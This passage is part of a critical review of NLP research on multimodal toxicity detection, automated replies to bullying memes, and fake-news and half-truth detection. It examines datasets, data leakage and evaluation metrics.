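The full model's accuracy was 94.29%. The text contributes most to the score, and adding picture and sound to the baseline raises it by only about one point. The synchronization module accounts for most of the remaining gain. Without cross-attention and the gate, the full model drops to 87.72, slightly below the baseline. The extra labels add half a point with all three inputs, and up to about two and a half with fewer inputs or a weaker text model. Severity is an odd helper task because severity 0 is the same as "not toxic", so the label already contains the answer to the main question.

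In one example from Maity and colleagues, a man says, in effect, "let us tell you our status now". None of the words is offensive, but his voice and face make it a threat. Only the version of the model that used text, audio and video labelled it correctly. In another clip, a speaker looks angry and uses negative words without being toxic. Every model got it wrong, because labelling it correctly requires knowing what happened just before.

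A more basic problem with the 94% is that utterances from the same video may have been in both the training and test sets. The researchers divided the data at random into 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing, repeated this ten times and averaged the results. They don't mention keeping each video's utterances together. If they split the data by utterance, then for a test utterance from a video with four utterances, there would be a 99% chance (1 − 0.2³) that at least one of the other three was in the training set. The model could then have scored well partly by recognising the voices, faces and quarrel from training instead of the toxicity.

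Splitting the data by video might not be enough either. The 4,021 utterances last about ten hours in total, or only 38 seconds per video. The researchers say they cut the downloads into smaller videos, so several of the 931 may well come from the same episode. A fair test would use whole series and channels that were left out of training. The baseline had the same advantage, so ToxVidLM may really be better, but 94% is probably too high for videos from a new source, though the published figures aren't enough to work out by how much.

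The stated aims are to help moderators find real cases with fewer false alarms and to help platforms comply with the law. But if the model misclassified 5.7% of both toxic and harmless utterances, and only 2.5% of utterances on a platform were toxic, about 70% of its flags would be false. The experiments used only this dataset and left out indirect toxicity. The researchers list that omission as a limitation, along with missing context and too little computing power for larger language models. Some newer models process text, sound and images together, so anyone repeating the study today might not need the synchronization module.

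### Written replies to bullying memes

IndicCONAN's replies answer hateful text. In *MemeGuard*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2024) generate interventions, which are messages posted in response to harmful memes or videos. They took 1,000 bullying memes from MultiBully and had three students write a reply to each. The first sentence of each reply responds to the specific meme, and the second makes a general appeal, such as to be respectful. The students took six to eight minutes to write each reply and earned eight rupees for it. The researchers used these replies only for testing, because MemeGuard doesn't need to be trained on replies.

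The system first uses a model to describe the meme. General vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, often misinterpret memes, so the researchers added a small trainable component to one of them, MiniGPT-4, and trained it on memes with written explanations. The system prompts the resulting model, VLMeme, for five things: a description of the meme, its social bias, its stereotype, its toxicity and its claims.

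VLMeme's answers can wander off the subject, so a filter follows. It splits them into sentences and uses another model, ImageBind, to turn each sentence and the meme into lists of numbers, s and m, that are directly comparable. It keeps a sentence only if the cosine similarity is above 0.5:

similarity = (s · m) / (|s| × |m|)

This removes sentences unrelated to the image, but similarity to the image is a poor guide to usefulness. For a picture of a girl in glasses, "A girl is wearing glasses" is a closer match than "the joke depends on the Hindi meaning of her name", but the second sentence is the one needed to write a reply.

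Finally, a general language model gets the caption and the surviving sentences, with the information that the meme is toxic, and writes the reply. The researchers tried five language models, of which GPT-3.5 Turbo did best. Raters scored its replies from 1 to 5:

| What GPT-3.5 Turbo received | Fits the meme | Persuasive | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 3.60 | 3.32 | 3.57 |
| Caption and MiniGPT-4's description | 3.82 | 3.47 | 3.61 |
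| Caption and VLMeme's answers | 3.95 | 3.91 | 4.05 |
| Caption and filtered answers (MemeGuard) | 4.16 | 3.97 | 4.13 |
| *Replies written by the students* | 4.87 | 4.46 | 4.91 |

VLMeme brought most of the improvement, and the filter mainly helped replies fit the meme. The figures in the last row are the same as the scores the students gave each other's replies, so they may overstate the quality of the students' work. FLAN-T5, a much smaller model, wrote fluently but scored only 2.24 for persuasiveness even with all the help.

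The automatic measures compare the generated replies with the students'. GPT-3.5 Turbo's BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, rose from 85.07 with the caption alone to 89.02 with MemeGuard. This gain is hard to judge because the researchers left the scores unscaled, and even unrelated sentences tend to get high unscaled scores. Overlap in wording stayed low, but this is not a serious flaw, since two good replies can use different words. Jha and colleagues write that MemeGuard beat every alternative on every automatic measure, but their own results contain exceptions. With the language model LLaMA, for example, ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, fell from 6.96 with the caption alone to 5.29 with MemeGuard.

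For the meme about Naina, one of the examples, FLAN-T5's reply was that there was nothing hateful in it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's reply with the filtered answers criticised judging people by their appearance or accessories but didn't mention eyesight. Its reply with only the caption was closer to the joke, saying that a name doesn't determine anyone's vision. One example proves little, but here the extra material seems to have made the reply less relevant. The reply about appearance would also fit many other memes, and may do little to defend a girl who is being mocked for her eyes.

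The researchers present interventions as a way to act against harm early, whereas moderation usually reacts late. They did not post any. "Persuasive" in the table means that a rater found a reply persuasive, and nobody asked the people who make or share such memes. The limits the researchers acknowledge include the small dataset, memes that VLMeme misreads, and language models that can't handle code-mixed captions. GPT-3.5 Turbo is now several generations old, and a current model would probably interpret the pun on Naina correctly. The researchers also warn that someone could use automatic replies to harass a group or silence lawful but unpopular opinions, a danger that better models would not remove. They recommend a legal definition of hate speech and human involvement in moderation.

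## Fake news, half-truths and fact-checking

A moderator can often recognise an insult from the post alone, but checking a claim takes evidence from outside the post, because a false claim can be worded exactly like a true one. The first systems that Bhattacharyya and his co-authors built judged a statement by its wording and its speaker, and only the later ones compared it with evidence.

### Six grades of truth

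*A Deep Ensemble Framework for Fake News Detection and Classification* (Roy, Basak and colleagues, 2018) uses LIAR, a collection of about 12,800 short political statements from the United States. Editors at PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, rated each statement as true, mostly true, half true, barely true, false or "pants on fire" (a blatant lie). LIAR also lists the speaker's name, job, party and state, the occasion, and how often the speaker had received each of the five ratings below "true".

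The system combines two kinds of neural network that were standard before BERT. Bi-LSTMs, which process a text word by word in both directions, handle the statement, its subject, the speaker's job and the occasion. Convolutional networks (CNNs), which pick out patterns in short runs of words, handle the speaker's name, party, state and rating history, and refine the output of the Bi-LSTMs. The system then merges the results in pairs, such as statement with party, and a final layer gives each of the six grades a probability.

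The system classified 44.87% of the test statements correctly and was one grade off on another 29%. The first system published for LIAR scored 27.4% and the best earlier one 41.5%, while always answering "half true", the largest class, would score 21%. But it labelled just 29 of the 207 true statements correctly, and rated 48 of them barely true or worse.

The rating history may be part of the reason, since it has no count for "true". A worse flaw is that its counts include the statement under test, so if a speaker has only one rating on record, the history reveals the answer. Roy and colleagues attribute one error to the model having no training data and hardly any history for the speaker, a Georgia Democrat. His history consists of a single rating, very probably the one the model was supposed to predict.

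Even without this leak, a speaker's record would be weak evidence, because habitual liars say many true things. Wording isn't much better evidence. PolitiFact rated the LIAR statement "Almost 100,000 people left Puerto Rico last year" mostly true, but it would sound just as plausible with 300,000.

*A Deep Learning Approach for Automatic Detection of Fake News* (Saikh, De and colleagues, 2020) shows how badly wording can fail as a sign of fake news. The study used two small collections of English news, each half fake. One paired real news stories with fake versions written by paid crowd workers, and the other consisted of celebrity gossip from the web. The best model got 83.3% right on the first collection and 79% on the second when it was trained and tested on the same one. But it had mostly learned how the fakes in that collection were written, so its accuracy fell to 54.3%, barely better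 than guessing, when it was trained on the rewritten news and tested on the gossip, and to 68.5% the other way round.

*News Title Can Be Deceptive* (Saikh, Basak and colleagues, 2019) and *A Deep Transfer Learning Approach For Fake News Detection* (2020) treat fake news detection as textual entailment, meaning whether one text supports another. Both test whether an article's body supports its headline. The 2020 paper also uses transfer learning, which reuses what a model has learned from other data. Comparing headline and body can catch a misleading headline, but would miss an invented story under a matching headline.

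### Detecting half-truths and rewriting them

In *Beware of deception*, Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues (2023) gave their model evidence about the claim itself. They studied half-truths, statements that contain some truth but mislead as a whole, usually because they leave something out. They started from LIAR-PLUS, which adds PolitiFact's justification for the rating to each LIAR statement.

They first shortened the justifications from about six sentences to one or two. An entailment model compares each sentence with the claim, and the program keeps the sentence that most clearly supports or contradicts the claim. It also keeps the most clearly neutral sentence, because a fact the speaker left out often neither supports nor contradicts the claim. Two evaluators checked 600 of the shortened versions and found enough information in 568.

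A BERT classifier then takes the claim and the shortened justification and chooses between true, half-true and false. Its F1 score was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for a version trained on the full justifications. It almost never mixed up true and false claims (2 cases out of 802). It found 408 of the 481 half-truths, but also put 96 true claims and 68 false ones in that class, so more than a quarter of its half-truth verdicts were wrong. (The published table has its axes swapped; the totals fit only this reading.)

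The score of 0.82 is not comparable with the 44.87% from 2018, because it is based on three classes instead of six and uses evidence from the article in which PolitiFact explained its verdict. One of the shortened justifications begins "However, the ad exaggerates", so a model can classify that claim without any other information about the ad.

The second half of the system rewrites half-true and false claims to make them true. One example is the claim "The Dolphins stadium renovation will create more than 4,000 new local jobs."

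1. The shortened justification objects that these jobs belong to a 25-month building project and include temporary positions.
2. A parser splits the claim into segments, and the entailment model looks for one that contradicts the evidence. If there is none, the program takes the segment least similar to the evidence. Here it blanks out everything after "create".
3. Another program marks the grammatical roles in the evidence, for example that "temporary positions" is the object of "include".
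4. T5, a language model from Google, fills the blank with the help of the marked evidence. Singamsetty and colleagues had trained it for this on 50,000 pairs of paraphrases, in which it had to restore missing words in one sentence from the other.
5. T5 produces five versions. The half-truth detector labels each one, and the program keeps those labelled true, or all five if there are none. From these it picks the version that shares the most words with the original.

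One of the five was "The Dolphins stadium renovation will create temporary jobs." This is arguably a new half-truth. According to the evidence, the jobs *include* temporary ones, and the new claim omits the figure of 4,000, which the evidence doesn't contradict.

Singamsetty and colleagues report two automatic scores. The average BLEU score of 0.88 between the edited claim and the original shows only that the edits are small. A system that changed nothing would score 1. The other is the "disinfo-debunk" score:

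edited claims that the detector labels true / all claims = 6,318 / 7,433 = 85%

The detector in this formula also chose the best of the system's five attempts in step 5, which gives the system an advantage. If the attempts were independent, an editor whose single edits passed only 32% of the time would still reach 85% (1 − 0.68⁵). Real attempts resemble each other, so the true rate for a single edit is probably higher than 32%, but the published figures don't include it. The rival systems, the best of which scored 62%, seem to have had only one attempt each.

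On the test set, the detector classified only 4% of unedited half-true and false claims as true, so the edits clearly change its classifications. However, the score can't show whether the edited claims are true. Singamsetty and colleagues note that the detector's accuracy limits the measure.

The human ratings are better evidence. Two annotators scored 100 edits from 1 (the system changed the wrong part) to 3 (correct), and the average was 2.3. At most 65% of the ratings can therefore have been a 3, so the system probably got at least a third of its edits partly or wholly wrong. It was still good for its time. In a blind comparison of 50 claims, four people gave it 2.42 and Tailor, the strongest rival, 1.36.

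The researchers also built a module that collects evidence from Google News for claims that nobody has checked yet. They had not tested it on a large scale.

### Removing the fact-checker's verdict

In *Recon, Answer, Verify*, Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025) addressed the problem of evidence that reveals the verdict. Their dataset, Politi-Fact-Only, has 2,982 PolitiFact claims in five nearly equal classes, with "pants on fire" merged into "false". Over about three months, three annotators deleted verdicts, definitions of the ratings and comments that revealed the rating from the articles, removing 18% of the text. Articles on false claims lost 25% of their text, and those on true claims lost 10%.

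One claim was that a photo showed a crash in Eminence, Indiana. The annotators deleted a sentence saying that people were mischaracterising an old picture, and another saying that the photo doesn't show Indiana weather. They kept the fact that a photographer took it in Fort Worth, Texas, in February 2021, so a model has to infer from the location that the photo doesn't show Indiana.

The cleaning was incomplete. A published example of a "mostly true" claim, by John McCain, still includes the remark that the facts put him "on pretty solid ground". Shukla and colleagues say they had to leave some cues in because the evidence would have made no sense without them. A fact-checker had also selected the evidence, and someone had already done what was surely the hardest part of the job, finding the photographer.

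Their own system, RAV, uses three agents, each a language model with its own instructions. The question agent receives the claim and any earlier answers, but not the evidence, and asks one simple question at a time. The answer agent uses the evidence to answer it. When the question agent needs no more answers, or after ten questions, the label agent gives a verdict based on the claim and the questions and answers.

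One test claim is that *The Shame of the Cities* exposed organised crime in Minneapolis and that its author died before the author of *L'Opoponax*. The question agent first asks who wrote the two books (Lincoln Steffens and Monique Wittig), then when they died (1936 and 2003), and finally whether the first book exposed organised crime in Minneapolis. It did, and the label agent marks the claim as supported by the evidence.

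The table shows macro F1 on the PolitiFact claims before and after the cleaning. All four systems use the language model LLaMA-3.1-70B. HiSS is an earlier system that also breaks claims into questions.

| System | Original articles | Cleaned articles | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain prompt | 0.57 | 0.32 | 25.6 |
| HiSS | 0.61 | 0.23 | 37.9 |
| RAV | 0.45 | 0.42 | 3.5 |
| RAV without any evidence | 0.22 | 0.26 | −4.1 |

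Shukla and colleagues put the average fall at 11.39%. This is the average, in percentage points, over eight systems, six of which are versions of RAV. One of the six is the version without evidence, whose score went up. The average therefore understates how much an ordinary system depends on the verdict cues: the plain prompt lost almost half its score. (In their preprint of July 2025, Shukla and colleagues had given the average fall as 22%.)

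RAV's score falls only slightly when the fact-checker's comments are removed because its label agent never sees the article, so few of those comments reach it in the first place. RAV does worse than the plain prompt on the original articles, and also on LIAR-RAW and RAWFC, two other collections where the evidence consists of explanations by fact-checkers. Its design is an advantage when the evidence excludes such comments, which more closely resembles the real task.

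The size of RAV's advantage is uncertain. The claimed 57.5% improvement is the average of its gains over HiSS and the plain prompt; its gain over the plain prompt alone is 31%. The scores are also noisy. The system in the last row of the table gets no evidence, so it should score the same on both versions, but its scores differ by four points. In another experiment in the same paper, RAV with the same language model scored 0.38 on the cleaned claims instead of 0.42. RAV is probably better than the plain prompt, by somewhere between six and ten points.

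A score of 0.42 is low, since guessing among five equal classes would give about 0.20. Three people reviewed 180 of RAV's errors on six datasets and agreed on the cause in 105. They attributed 27% of these to the answer agent, 20% to the question agent, 11% to the label agent, and the other 42% to insufficient evidence or a doubtful official label. In one case of agent error, RAV added an artist's 18 solo exhibitions and more than 30 joint ones to get "over 48", then rejected the claim that he had had about 50.

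Current models would rarely get that sum wrong. LLaMA-3.1-70B dates from 2024, and the researchers left out commercial models because of their cost. The problem with newer models is that they may have memorized the verdicts from PolitiFact articles in their training data. Running RAV without evidence helps check for this, and its score of 0.26 suggests that LLaMA had memorized little.

Finding evidence is still the weak point. On 500 claims from another dataset, AVeriTeC, RAV had no evidence to work with, and its answer agent got only 42% of the questions right. Shukla and colleagues plan to add a search component and to let the system mark claims it cannot verify.

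### Data from India

These main systems all rely on English-language claims, mostly American ones. LIAR, LIAR-PLUS and Politi-Fact-Only all come from PolitiFact, and a detector trained on that website's definition of "half true" may be of little use for a rumour in Hindi.

Ekbal's group in Patna built a dataset in Indian languages, though Bhattacharyya was not a co-author. In *MMM* (2022), Gupta, Kumari and colleagues collected 10,473 news items with pictures in Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, with funding from the HELIOS project. They were looking for real photos with false captions. For each item, they ran a reverse image search and saved up to four earlier uses of the picture from reputable websites. A simple model classified 74% of the items correctly from text and picture alone, and 89% when it also had the earlier uses. The full system, which compares the old and new contexts and adds the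 emotion in the picture, reached 96%.

The gain from 74% to 89% is good evidence that context helps, but part of it may come from another leak. A reverse search for a well-known fake can return a fact-checker's article about it, and Gupta and colleagues do not describe removing such articles. A model can also use the items' sources as a shortcut, much as with the Hindi hostile posts labelled "fake", because all the false items come from fact-checking sites and all the real ones from two news outlets.

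*BharatGather* (2026), a newer dataset by Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, covers rumours about mass gatherings in India, such as the Kumbh Mela pilgrimage and the farmers' protests. It has 14,646 records: 10,691 from five Indian fact-checking sites, 360 from news videos on YouTube, and 3,595 that a language model wrote by rephrasing or subtly distorting existing ones. Removing duplicates left 10,347 records for the main experiment. BERT classified 96.1% of the test records correctly.

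That result comes from wording alone, as in 2018. For most records, the researchers split a fact-check into the rumour, which they labelled false, and the journalists' finding, which they labelled true. BERT can do well by telling rumours from corrections, without any information about what happened at the Kumbh Mela. Bramhecha and colleagues acknowledge that the true and false texts are easy to tell apart. They also say that nearly all the text is in English, although rumours at these gatherings often spread in Hindi and regional languages.
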